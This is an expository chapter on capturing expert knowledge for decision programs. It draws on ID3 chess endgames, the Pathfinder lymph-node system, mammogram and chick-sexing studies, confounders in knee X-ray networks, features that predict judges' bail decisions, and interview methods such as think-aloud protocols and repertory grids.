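Quinlan developed ID3 in response to a chess problem that Michie set while teaching at Stanford in 1978. One side has a king and rook, and the other has a king and knight. In the first version, the program had to recognise positions in which the rook's side could capture the knight or give checkmate on its next move, whatever the knight's side did. A chess master can usually see this within seconds.

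Quinlan then tried a harder version of the problem, which required looking one move further ahead. Masters could take half a minute over a position and occasionally got it wrong. Michie reports that Quinlan worked out 49 features and gave ID3 a set of 715 positions. ID3 built a tree with 84 tests in 34 seconds. The tree ran five times faster than the best search program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken him months to write.

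The 34 seconds don't include the time spent finding the 49 features. Michie acknowledges that ID3 relied on a lot of human work to find them but doesn't say how long it took. In early work on learning chess from examples, defining suitable features generally took most of the effort. Quinlan also started working on a program to find relevant features automatically, which suggests that he didn't consider this the easy part.

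Features are hard to find in chess, even though anyone can see where all the pieces are. A list of the pieces' squares is a poor starting point for learning, because moving one piece by one square can change the result. A useful feature describes how the pieces relate to each other, such as whether a king can protect its knight in time. Players may recognise many such patterns without having names for them.

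Chess has a big advantage because a computer can work out the correct result for every position in a small endgame. A designer can then search for two positions with the same features but different results, and add a feature to tell them apart. Someone diagnosing plants has no complete list of cases and may not notice a missing feature until the program makes a mistake.

When Michie's group showed Quinlan's tree to a chess master, he couldn't make sense of any of it. Shapiro set out to produce rules that people could understand. In his method, structured induction, a chess expert first breaks the problem into smaller questions. For each question, the expert supplies features and example positions, and ID3 learns a small tree. That tree's answer then becomes a feature in the tree above it.

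Shapiro tested this on endgames in which White has a king and a pawn one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. With White to move, there are 209,718 legal positions, of which White wins 129,825. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, supplied examples. The resulting nine small trees, arranged on four levels, together classified the positions with 100% accuracy.

In structured induction, the expert provided much more than a list of features. By breaking the problem up, he explained which questions matter and how their answers fit together, and the program worked out only the details. The method is therefore evidence that experts can describe the outline of a procedure, even if they struggle to write a complete set of rules.

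Some of Shapiro's features also involved a lot of reasoning. For example, to determine whether White can safely capture the black rook, or whether Black can renew a check to good advantage, a program has to look ahead at possible moves. Shapiro first wrote one of the nine parts as ordinary program code and later turned it into a subproblem with its own features and tree. A question that had been a feature became a decision procedure, much as "will this decoy send a missile into us?" could be either in the missile game.

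Michie describes uses of the same approach outside chess. A system for predicting severe thunderstorms had 30 small rules learned from about 140 examples. Another, for finding faults in large electrical transformers, agreed with the expert behind it in all 30 test cases. That is a good result on the decision test, but it comes from only one expert and few cases.

### Pathfinder

Experts can also supply features and probabilities and let a formula combine them. Researchers at Stanford University and the University of Southern California took this approach with Pathfinder, a system that helps pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. It covered more than 60 diseases and more than 100 features visible under a microscope. Its expert was the pathologist Bharat Nathwani.

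For each disease, Nathwani estimated how often each feature would take each of its possible values. The first version of Pathfinder then used Bayes' theorem with the assumption that, among patients with the same disease, one feature tells you nothing about another:

$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{findings}) \propto P(\text{disease}) \times P(\text{finding}_1\mid\text{disease}) \times P(\text{finding}_2\mid\text{disease}) \times \dots$$

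Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, report how long each part of the work took. The second version also represented how features depend on each other:

| Work | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features and diseases | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Mapping how features depend on each other | None | 35 hours |
| Estimating probabilities | 40 hours (16,620 numbers) | 39 hours (13,736 numbers) |

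Naming the features was the quick part here, unlike in chess, probably because pathologists already share a vocabulary for what they see under a microscope. Quinlan had to work out features for a question that chess players had never needed to describe so precisely.

To test the system, another pathologist examined 53 cases and entered the features she saw. Nathwani then looked only at her list and estimated the probability of each disease. The researchers combined his estimates with how harmful each kind of misdiagnosis would be to find the best diagnosis for the patient. The first version of Pathfinder gave the same diagnosis in 47 cases and the second in 50.

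This is close to a rule test because it checks whether what the expert stated leads to the same decisions as his own judgment. Nathwani did very well on it, though he never had to write a rule. But agreement with him doesn't show that the diagnoses were correct, since he supplied both the probabilities and the standard for judging the diagnoses.

### The same knowledge with different formulas

An expert's statements can also look much worse than they are if the formula that combines them is bad. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013; first presented in 1988) applied three formulas to the same estimates from Nathwani. The first was the version of Bayes' theorem above. The second, odds-likelihood updating, made a further assumption about patients who don't have the disease, which tended to make its conclusions less decisive. The third was a method the team had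 developed earlier, inspired by the Dempster–Shafer theory of belief.

The third formula calculates how strongly each finding suggests a disease, a number $s_k$ from 0 to 1, and combines these numbers as follows:

$$\text{belief} = 1 - (1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_n)$$

The third formula's main problem is that it can't count a finding as evidence against a disease. In an invented example, diseases A and B are equally common. One finding occurs in 80% of patients with A and 40% of those with B. Another occurs in no patients with A and half of those with B. A patient with both findings can't have A, so Bayes' theorem gives A a probability of zero. The formula gives the second finding a strength of 0 for A, so the finding doesn't change the belief in A. After rescaling the beliefs to add up to 1, the formula still gives A 40%.

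Nathwani rated each formula's conclusions from 0 to 10 without being told which formula produced them. The averages give more weight to common diseases. The last column shows how often the most likely disease was also the best diagnosis according to his own probabilities.

| Formula | Average rating | Agreed with Nathwani |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 8.52 | 17 of 24 cases |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 of 24 cases |
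| Dempster–Shafer method | 0.03 | 12 of 24 cases |

The ratings exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the worst formula still reached the same diagnosis in half of the cases. Nathwani had also thought that an early version of the program, which used the Dempster–Shafer method, worked fairly well. The team then switched it to Bayes' theorem without telling him. His knowledge of lymph nodes hadn't changed, but after a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

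So when an expert system performs badly, as the one with the soybean pathologists' rules did, its designers may have combined good information badly.

The form of the question mattered too. At first, Nathwani gave two numbers for each disease and finding: how strongly the finding suggested the disease, and how often the finding occurred in patients who had it. He kept insisting that the second number was much more reliable. The team eventually discarded the first set of numbers and calculated replacements from the second set.

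Heckerman and Nathwani found a similar benefit from breaking up difficult questions. In the first version of Pathfinder, Nathwani had to estimate how often the contents of certain large cells would be a particular colour in each disease. The colour depends on the kind of cell, so he had to average over the possibilities in his head. In the second version, he first estimated how common each kind of cell was, then the colour for each kind. He rated the second version's conclusions at least a point and a half higher in 12 cases, and better estimates from questions like this contributed to the higher rating in five of them.

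Some of Nathwani's original estimates were wrong. He had clearly explained his belief that clusters of a certain immune cell never appear in most of the diseases, but while testing the system he saw small numbers of them where he didn't expect any. He watched for them in his daily work over the next year and then gave better estimates.

The researchers had another reason for asking someone else to enter the features. They found that expert pathologists tend to see many features at once and reach a diagnosis immediately. When asked what they saw on the slide, the experts mostly reported features that confirmed that diagnosis. Heckerman and Nathwani thought it was very difficult to train experts out of this habit, and essentially impossible to tell whether the training had worked. Nathwani could list more than 100 features that matter in lymph-node disease, but the diagnosis may already influence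 which features an expert lists for a particular slide.

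## Which features do experts leave out?

Even a list as long as Nathwani's can be incomplete. A feature can be missing for three quite different reasons:

| Why the feature is missing | Example | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts use it but can't name it | Whatever makes a mammogram look wrong at a glance | Studying what experts respond to |
| Experts know it but don't think to mention it | The labour-ward room with the heart monitors | Showing experts real cases or a program's mistakes |
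| No expert has noticed it | Something in knee X-rays that predicts pain | Records of what happened to patients |

In better interviews, experts might have mentioned the heart monitors. But no interview can reveal a feature that nobody has noticed, and better interviews may not help when experts respond to something without knowing what it is.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes say that a mammogram looks bad before they have found anything wrong in it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues tested this impression in four experiments with 49 breast-imaging specialists, reported in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*. The radiologists saw each image for half a second and then rated how abnormal it was. In most of the experiments, they also clicked on the most likely place for an abnormality. The researchers chose subtle cancers, 18 millimetres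 across on average.

They scored the ratings with a measure called $d'$:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of abnormal images that a radiologist calls abnormal, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal images she calls abnormal. The function $z$ converts each share into a number of standard deviations. Someone who guesses scores 0. The last column of the table shows the accuracy each score represents for a radiologist who sees equal numbers of normal and abnormal images and makes both kinds of mistake equally often.

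| What the radiologists saw | $d'$ | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both breasts, one with cancer | 1.14 | 72% |
| One breast, with cancer | 1.16 | 72% |
| One breast, opposite the one with cancer | 0.59 | 62% |
| A small patch containing the cancer | 1.47 | 77% |
| A patch of the same breast without the cancer | 0.33 | 57% |
| A patch of the opposite breast | 0.40 | 58% |

Radiologists score about 2.5 to 3 when they read mammograms normally, so they do worse with only a glimpse. They clearly got some information from the glimpse, but they couldn't say where in the image it came from. With both breasts on the screen, they clicked on the abnormality in 21% of abnormal cases, compared with the 18% expected from random clicks, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

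Their success with the opposite breast is more surprising, because it had no visible cancer. The patches suggest that the signal is spread through the tissue. Each patch covered about an eighth of a breast, and if eight patches gave independent information, a whole opposite breast would score:

$$\sqrt{8} \times 0.40 \approx 1.13$$

The actual score was 0.59, so different patches probably give much of the same information.

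Evans and colleagues also tried to work out what the radiologists were responding to. It seems to be some aspect of fine texture, but the researchers couldn't say which. Leaving only the fine detail in the image barely changed the score (0.97, against 1.06 for the full image), while leaving only the coarse patterns cut it to 0.26. The radiologists can't just be responding to a difference between the left and right breasts, because they did as well with one breast as with two. Their ratings also didn't rise with the density of the breast tissue, although the researchers accept that a larger experiment might find a link.

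This is a learned skill. In an earlier experiment by the same group, 55 radiologists did better than chance even when some of them saw the images for only a quarter of a second, while people without medical training did not. Specialists who screen cervical smears also did better than chance on images of smears, but they couldn't locate the abnormality either.

The experiments are only indirect evidence that the feature has no name. The researchers asked radiologists where the abnormality was, not what they had noticed, and some might have been able to describe the texture. Half a second is also very little time to examine an image, though more time may not help much with this signal. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, compared half a second with unlimited viewing and found no consistent difference in radiologists' performance.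 The radiologists beat chance, but the signal was weak.

It may also appear early. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists mammograms that had seemed normal when they were taken, from women who later developed breast cancer. *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* reports that they could sense an abnormality before there were clear signs of cancer.

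A designer may be able to use this signal in a program even if no radiologist can name it. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* (2023) reports that computer-calculated texture measurements can predict radiologists' first impressions of a mammogram. Radiologists asked to list features probably would not have named these measurements.

### Teaching people to sex chicks

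Chick sexers are experts who separate day-old female chicks from males so that egg producers don't waste feed on the males. Chick sexers say they often have no idea how they decide, as Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing*. Researchers have still put much of the skill into words.

For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. Chick sexers look at the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead inside the chick's rear opening. The researchers gave Carlson 18 pictures and asked him to circle the critical area in each. When they compared the circled areas, they saw that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of this difference, and he agreed that it was what mattered.

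They then tested 36 students and academics with no experience of chick sexing. Everyone sorted the 18 pictures twice. Between the two rounds, half of them spent about a minute reading a page of instructions on how to find the bead and what shapes to look for. Nobody learned which answers were correct.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
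| Novices who didn't | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professional chick sexers | 72% | – |

The instructions also changed which pictures the novices got wrong. Before the novices read them, their scores for individual pictures correlated at only 0.21 with the professionals' scores. Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, so the two groups found much the same pictures difficult.

A minute of reading hadn't made the novices better than professionals, who reached about 99% accuracy with live chicks. The pictures showed many rare and difficult types of bead, and the professionals couldn't squeeze a doubtful bead to see how its shape changed, as they could with a live chick. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each type of bead by how common it is, the professionals' score rose to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%.

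The test also favoured the rule, because the researchers had found it by examining the same 18 pictures. The rule might do worse on new pictures, but it is unlikely to be a quirk of those 18, since some chick sexers had already described male beads as "round" and female ones as "pointy".

Chick sexers could explain more of their skill than their reputation suggests. They knew they looked at the bead, and some had words for its shape. None of the five professionals remembered seeing simple diagrams during training. They had learned by sexing live chicks and having experts check the results. They spent years learning the rare types that the simple rule doesn't cover, and Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of these types would have saved much of that time.

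The way the researchers found the feature is useful to designers. Carlson showed the researchers where to look, and they worked out what differed there. An expert who says "I just see it" may still be able to circle the relevant part of a picture. This wouldn't have worked with the half-second mammograms, because the radiologists didn't know what to circle.

### Knee pain and the standard grade

Doctors grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on an X-ray, using a scale developed decades ago from white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from damage that is visible on the X-ray but doesn't count towards the grade.

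Researchers tested these explanations on 4,172 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study. They trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays and then tried it on patients it hadn't seen. To find out how much of the racial gap each measure of severity could explain, they fitted:

$$\text{pain} = a + b \times \text{group} + c \times \text{severity}$$

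Here group is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, so $b$ is the gap that remains between Black patients and others with equally severe knee disease.

| Measure of severity | Remaining gap (on a 100-point pain scale) | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – |
| Standard grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Neural network | 6.1 | 43% |

The network also explained more of the gap in pain between poorer and richer patients (32%, compared with 16% for the grade) and between patients with and without a college degree (30%, compared with 8%).

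The network could do this because the researchers trained it mainly to predict the patients' own reports of pain. If they had trained it only to reproduce doctors' grades, nothing in the training would have led it to learn what the grades leave out. The standard grade and 18 other features that radiologists record accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, and something else in the X-rays accounted for the rest.

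Experts' experience may affect what they notice, just as training data affected the network. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups explained 4.9 times as much as the standard grade, on average. Doctors who developed a scale from one population could have missed signs that are more common in another.

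Even so, neither measure predicted individual pain well. The network accounted for 16% of the variation in pain and the grade for 10%. The researchers also couldn't tell which features of the knee the network was using. A designer could feed its predictions into another program, but wouldn't have a new feature that a doctor could look for.

### When a new feature is a confounder

A network that predicts pain from a knee X-ray may be relying on something other than the knee. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes researchers who used X-rays from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative to train networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, neither of which can be seen in a knee. Given one patient who avoided beer and one who didn't, the network correctly identified which was which 73% of the time, compared with 63% for refried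 beans.

A network can tell with over 95% accuracy which of the Initiative's clinics took an X-ray, and the clinics had different kinds of patients. If people near one clinic drink less beer, recognising that clinic's images is one way a network could predict beer drinking better than chance. The same could happen with pain. The researchers who raised this problem are also interested in predicting pain. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (2023), Hill, Byrum and colleagues trained a network on more than 50,000 of the Initiative's X-rays.

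The researchers who studied the racial gap checked for several such problems. Their network predicted pain better than the standard grade even among patients of the same race, so it wasn't simply recognising race. They found no sign that it relied on body weight or on a pattern specific to one clinic. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those whose X-rays the network rated as worse were more likely to have severe pain later. These results are good evidence that the network learned something about knees, though they can't rule out every confounder. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) presents the network as an example of using machine learning to remedy unequal treatment, but the network can do that only if its predictions reflect the condition of the knee and not a confounder.

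Other medical images have caused similar problems. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) mentions networks that detected collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a network could miss untreated patients, who need it most. *Who Is the Surgeon Now* (2026), a review of AI in orthopaedics, describes networks that seemed to predict hip fractures, but their performance collapsed when researchers balanced the confounders.

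Looking at where a network focuses isn't enough to catch these mistakes. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), researchers covered different parts of medical images and found that networks could rely on irrelevant regions. They also warn that a network may focus on the right region but use the wrong feature there.

A more direct test is to change one thing in an image and see how the predictions change. *RoentMod* (2026) adds signs of a disease to chest X-rays that had none. When researchers added signs of one disease, existing networks often gave higher probabilities for other diseases too. Once someone can describe a newly found feature, this kind of test can show whether a program responds to the feature itself or to something that usually appears with it.

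### What the judges' decisions revealed

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a way to put a program's discoveries into words. They studied judges in North Carolina who decide whether to jail people awaiting trial. By law, the decision should depend on the risk a defendant poses. But a neural network given only defendants' booking photographs accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. Age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial traits that psychologists had already studied explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions.

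To find out what else the network was using, the researchers worked through these steps:

1. They generated an artificial face and altered it to raise or lower the network's predicted chance of jail. In one pair, the chance was 13% for one version and 41% for the other.
2. They showed 54 people 50 such pairs each, asked which defendant the judge would jail, and told them whether they were right. People began close to chance but reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs.
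3. They asked these people to describe the difference. Nearly 40% mentioned how well groomed the defendant was.
4. They had other people rate real booking photographs for grooming, and checked the ratings against the network's predictions and the judges' decisions.
5. They repeated the process with pairs matched on grooming. This time, about 22% of the comments mentioned how full or heavy the face was.

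The task was much easier with altered faces because two real faces differ in many irrelevant ways. People who saw pairs of real photographs were right only 51% of the time.

Judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well groomed or had fuller faces. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between those with the fullest and thinnest faces, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent offences. These average differences are substantial, but grooming and fullness together explained less than 1% of the variation in individual decisions.

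To find out whether people in the courts already knew this, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base these decisions on. The staff talked about criminal records, judges' misunderstandings of the law and the social circumstances behind a record. Race was the only aspect of appearance they mentioned. The staff then looked at pairs of real photographs, matched on race and sex, and guessed which defendant the judge had jailed. When the researchers then asked what mattered about appearance, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

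Seeing the photographs prompted some people to name features that hadn't come up before. They may have remembered these features from court or thought of them on the spot. Either way, a designer who had asked only the general question would have missed them.

The staff evidently also used something in the faces that the network did not, and nobody has worked out what it was. Their guesses explained 1.65% of the variation in judges' decisions, and the network's predictions explained 1.66%. Together they explained 3.38%, whereas combining them would have helped very little if both had relied on the same features. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 360 guesses.

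The researchers didn't ask any judges these questions. Judges might take grooming into account without realising it, or they might know they do but not admit it. The answers from defenders and legal aid staff show only that people who watch judges at work don't readily name grooming.

We also don't know whether grooming and facial fullness cause judges to decide differently. The correlations remained after the researchers allowed for whether defendants looked poor, mentally ill or likely to abuse drugs. In an experiment, members of the public made pretend detention decisions about faces that the researchers had altered at random, and they were more likely to jail the less groomed and thinner-faced versions. This supports a causal effect, but these people weren't judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan say only a field experiment could settle the question.

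### Whether to copy what experts do

If grooming does influence judges, adding it to the list of features would make a program better at predicting their decisions, so it would pass the decision test. But Ludwig and Mullainathan stress that the photographs predict what judges do, not what defendants do, and they tentatively attribute the link to judges' mistakes. If they are right, a program that used grooming to decide whom to jail would repeat the mistake of holding untidiness against defendants, and would do so more consistently than the judges do.

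Designers therefore need to check whether a newly found feature predicts the outcome they care about. For pretrial decisions, that outcome is whether defendants commit crimes or miss court after release. This is hard to check from the records, because nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Even if a feature predicts the outcome, it can still be unfair to use, as race might be.

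Leaving a biased feature off the list may not remove its influence. If untidy defendants are more often homeless, a program trained on judges' decisions could use the lack of a home address to reproduce some of the same bias. A program trained on outcomes doesn't copy the judges in this way, just as the knee network, which was trained on patients' pain, didn't simply copy the standard grade.

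## Why is reasoning hard to state, and which ways of asking help?

An expert may leave a step out of an explanation because practice has made it automatic, because she never had words for it, or because she is guessing at her own reasons. The cause affects which ways of asking are likely to help.

### Why experts struggle to explain themselves

The philosopher Michael Polanyi's phrase "we know more than we can tell" describes tacit knowledge. In *We Know More Than We Can Tell*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer gives the example of a native English speaker who hears "I could not agree to you". She senses at once that something is wrong but may not be able to name the grammatical rule.

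Other people may be able to describe knowledge that an expert can't state. Gigerenzer mentions baseball outfielders, who catch fly balls by following a rule they aren't fully aware of. Once researchers had worked out the rule, coaches could teach it to novices, much as a page of instructions taught people to sex chicks. Questioning an expert harder may reveal little of this kind of knowledge, but studying what she does can uncover it.

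Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. Someone may not notice what influenced her, or may notice it without realising that it had any effect. When asked for reasons, she works out what would plausibly have caused her decision, much as an onlooker would.

If they are right, an onlooker with the same information should explain a decision about as well as the person who made it. Morris and colleagues' study of homes and films counts against this, because observers did worse than the people who had made the choices. But the theory fits well with the family doctors who wrongly believed that family history had swayed them, since their training would have made it a plausible reason.

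Practice can also hide steps that a person once knew. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of a learner driver who has to remind herself to check her blind spot, while an experienced driver checks it without thinking. Psychologists describe this as declarative knowledge, which a person can state, becoming procedural knowledge, which shows in what she does. On this account, a trainee might explain a task better than a veteran, and an unusual case might bring back steps the veteran normally skips. *Modeling Expertise*, a 1991 chapter from the US National Academies, describes a study in which dermatologists recognised typical skin diseases faster than novices did, but atypical ones more slowly. The chapter suggests that the atypical cases forced the dermatologists to reason step by step.

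The psychologist Gary Klein thinks experts often don't compare options. They recognise a familiar kind of situation, and a good response comes to mind. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making. An expert who decides this way has no weights to report, though she may be able to say what the situation reminded her of.

An experiment that Larrick and Feiler describe shows how much of a skill can lie in knowing where to look. Doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of every feature visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse when they used the list, with or without the photograph. Everything on the list was true, but only some of it mattered to the diagnosis. The experienced doctors seem to have been better at finding the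 features that mattered when they looked in their usual way.

Experts may also have no consistent procedure to describe. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, points out that experts, like everyone else, find it difficult to weigh and combine many features. If a doctor combines 13 features differently from one day to the next, a persistent interviewer may get her to state a neater rule than any she follows.

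Some experts also have a reason to hide how they decide. Gigerenzer asked hundreds of executives how often they ultimately made important professional decisions by gut feeling. Most would never admit in public to deciding this way, and many feared blame if a decision they couldn't explain went wrong. An interviewer who asks such people for their reasons may get the ones easiest to defend.

### What people can report while they work

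The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argue that, under certain conditions, people can put their thinking into words without changing its course. They can report only what is in working memory, the small amount of information that someone holds in mind at once.

Researchers get more trustworthy reports when people say whatever comes to mind while doing the task, without being asked to explain or justify it. Looking for reasons can change how people think. Asking questions afterwards is riskier, because people forget what they were thinking and may fill the gaps with guesses. Even under good conditions, people won't report an automatic step that never enters working memory.

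This would help explain why features are easier to report than procedures. A doctor who notices that a patient's cholesterol is high has that fact in mind and can say it. She may be aware of the resulting inclination to prescribe, but not of the process that produced it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* quotes a similar view from the psychologist George Mandler, that often "only the products of cognitive and mental processes are available".

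But what experts can report depends more on what they pay attention to than on whether it is a feature or a procedure. A radiologist can report a checklist that she works through deliberately, but not a texture she never consciously notices. So Gombolay and colleagues' claim should hold best for decisions that experts make quickly, after long practice, using features that already have names.

*Modeling Expertise* adds that experts can describe the steps they take more readily than the reasons for them. Its example comes from the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld, who solved problems aloud for students. One problem was to find how the roots of a polynomial relate to those of the polynomial with its coefficients in reverse order. Schoenfeld tried quadratics, saw nothing useful, and moved on to an even simpler case:

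$$ax + b = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x = -\frac{b}{a} \qquad\qquad bx + a = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x = -\frac{a}{b}$$

Each root is 1 divided by the other, which suggested a pattern to look for in the harder cases. Students could copy the strategy of trying simpler cases. But when Schoenfeld gave up on the roots of the quadratics, he said only, "I don't really see anything that I can push or that'll generalize." A student couldn't learn from this how to tell a promising result from an unpromising one.

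The chapter also describes a 1988 study by Hanisch and colleagues that comes close to comparing features and procedures directly. When the researchers asked expert telephone operators to identify features of a phone system, the operators mostly gave declarative knowledge. When the operators had to act in particular situations, their actions revealed procedural knowledge. But because they gave the features in words and the procedures in actions, the study doesn't show how well they could have put their procedures into words.

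A better test would ask the same experts for both features and written rules, then compare two programs on the same new cases. One program would learn from past decisions using the experts' features, and the other would follow their rules. The soybean study came fairly close, although the researchers had decided how to score the written rules.

### Twenty doctors thinking aloud

In *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values* (2004), Backlund, Skånér and colleagues followed Ericsson and Simon's approach with 20 family doctors in the Stockholm area. Each doctor decided whether to prescribe a cholesterol drug in six cases based on real patients. Information about each patient appeared gradually over six screens, and the researcher prompted any doctor who fell silent for more than 10 to 15 seconds.

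The researchers then divided the recordings into statements. For each one, they noted which fact about the patient it concerned and whether it counted for or against prescribing.

The doctors most often repeated a fact about the patient. Only 32 statements, or 1.6 per doctor, expressed a rule, for example that a man with angina should have a cholesterol level below 5. Of these, 24 concerned the two patients with angina or diabetes, for whom the Swedish guidelines allowed a simple rule. For the other four, doctors following the guidelines had to estimate the risk of heart disease over the next ten years and use 20% as the cutoff. Only two doctors mentioned a numerical risk.

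The doctors may have been able to state their rules, but Backlund and colleagues had told them only to voice their thoughts, because asking for explanations might have changed how they decided. After the six cases, the researchers asked them to describe freely how they usually reason about patients with high cholesterol. Some clearly knew the guidelines and gave reasons for not following them strictly, so thinking aloud had missed some of what they could say about their reasoning.

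It was better at showing why doctors disagreed. One patient smoked, which doctors gave as a reason to prescribe in 21 statements and as a reason not to in ten. They also disagreed about an overweight man with angina. One said, "He has angina and he has overweight so I will treat him", and another said, "I would like him to reduce his weight first." But they almost always agreed on whether diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease counted for or against prescribing.

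Backlund and colleagues think the doctors were viewing the same fact from different perspectives. Smoking and excess weight are risks that might justify a drug, but a patient could also change them instead of taking one. The family doctors in Plymouth had disagreed about smoking in a similar way. A designer who heard these remarks would know to ask which treatment each doctor had in mind before deciding how much smoking should count.

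The doctors also disagreed about cholesterol itself. Across all six cases, 46 statements counted a patient's level in favour of the drug and 39 counted it against. In at least four cases, roughly equal numbers of statements counted the same level for and against the drug, perhaps because the doctors had different ideas of what was high. Thinking aloud can therefore reveal that experts use different thresholds, though finding out what they are may take further questions.

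The doctors mostly mentioned only arguments that supported their decision. Some may have made up their minds early and then looked for reasons. Ten of them also rated their willingness to prescribe as each case unfolded, and these ratings agreed well with the direction of their remarks. That is good evidence that the remarks tracked the doctors' leanings, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons caused those leanings.

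### Interviews, grids and comparisons

In a free interview, a designer asks experts how they decide. This is a good way to learn a field's vocabulary and general principles, but *Modeling Expertise* warns that such methods don't typically reveal the procedures that go with them.

Watching experts work shows what they do but not why. The chapter imagines a technician who finds a flashing light, a dial that is off and a warning tone. She checks the power supply, swaps a board and resets a gauge. She may be responding to each signal separately, or she may have recognised one fault that needs all three steps. An observer can't tell which until a machine shows only some of the signals, and by then he may have learned the wrong rule.

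In a repertory grid interview, experts name features by comparing examples. The interviewer picks three cases and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The psychologist George Kelly developed the underlying theory for clinical psychology, and knowledge engineers later borrowed the method.

Suppose an interviewer tries this with triage nurse A, who sends in pale, clammy patients but didn't put this on her list. He picks three patients she remembers, Adams, Brown and Clark. She says that Adams and Clark looked grey and sweaty, while Brown had a good colour. This gives the interviewer a scale, and he asks her to rate two more patients on it. Another set of three patients produces a second scale, from chatty to quiet:

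| Patient | Good colour (1) to grey and sweaty (5) | Chatty (1) to quiet (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 5 | 5 |
| Brown | 1 | 2 |
| Clark | 4 | 4 |
| Davis | 2 | 2 |
| Ellis | 5 | 4 |

The interviewer can now check whether the scales measure much the same thing. The ratings differ by 2 points in total, and the largest possible difference is 4 points for each of the five patients, or 20:

$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{2}{20} = 0.90$$

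He might then ask whether being quiet matters in itself or is just another sign that a patient is very ill. The grid has revealed a feature the nurse left off her list, but it doesn't show how she uses that feature. The features she names also depend on which patients are chosen. If all three had looked grey and sweaty, she would have had no reason to mention it.

Paired comparisons are better for finding weights. The interviewer describes two cases and asks which is more urgent. Nurse A adds 2 to a patient's pain score for a fever, although she gave fever most of her 100 points. Suppose the interviewer compares a feverish patient whose pain is 4 with three patients who have no fever:

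| Pain of the patient without a fever | Who is more urgent? |
|---|---|
| 5 | The feverish patient |
| 6 | Neither |
| 7 | The patient without a fever |

These answers show that a fever counts as much as 2 points of pain, without the nurse having to give a number. Twenty patients would make $20 \times 19 / 2 = 190$ pairs, so the interviewer has to choose the most informative ones.

The method works less well for nurse B, who sends in anyone with a fever or pain above 5. Her rule doesn't rank the patients she sends in, so if an interviewer insists on a ranking, she may invent preferences that play no part in her decisions.

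### Asking about real cases and showing mistakes

Cognitive task analysis is a family of more structured methods for finding out how people think through a task. One is the critical decision method, which Klein adapted from work by John Flanagan. The interviewer asks about an unusual real case and probes for details with questions such as "What were your specific goals at this time?"

Unusual cases can reveal features that experts don't think of as part of their routine. Bolger repeats Paul Meehl's example of predicting where someone will go. A forecast based on the person's habits may work well until he breaks a leg. Few people would put "broken leg" on a list of what usually matters, but anyone describing the week it happened would mention it. Asking about a difficult heart patient might likewise have brought up the labour ward's heart monitors.

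Applied cognitive task analysis focuses more on ordinary work. The interviewer and the expert first draw a simple diagram of the task. They then go through the skills that each difficult part requires, a step that The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, calls a knowledge audit. The interviewer asks for concrete examples and why a beginner might find that part hard. *Designing for implementation* studied how hospital trauma staff in Alberta screen patients for violence by a partner, using the critical decision method for critical or atypical cases and applied cognitive task analysis for the usual flow of work.

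Medical researchers use these interviews much more often than thinking aloud. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, counted 36 studies that used the critical decision method, 30 that used task-analysis interviews and only four that used thinking aloud. These counts reflect researchers' preferences and don't measure how accurately each method recovers experts' reasoning.

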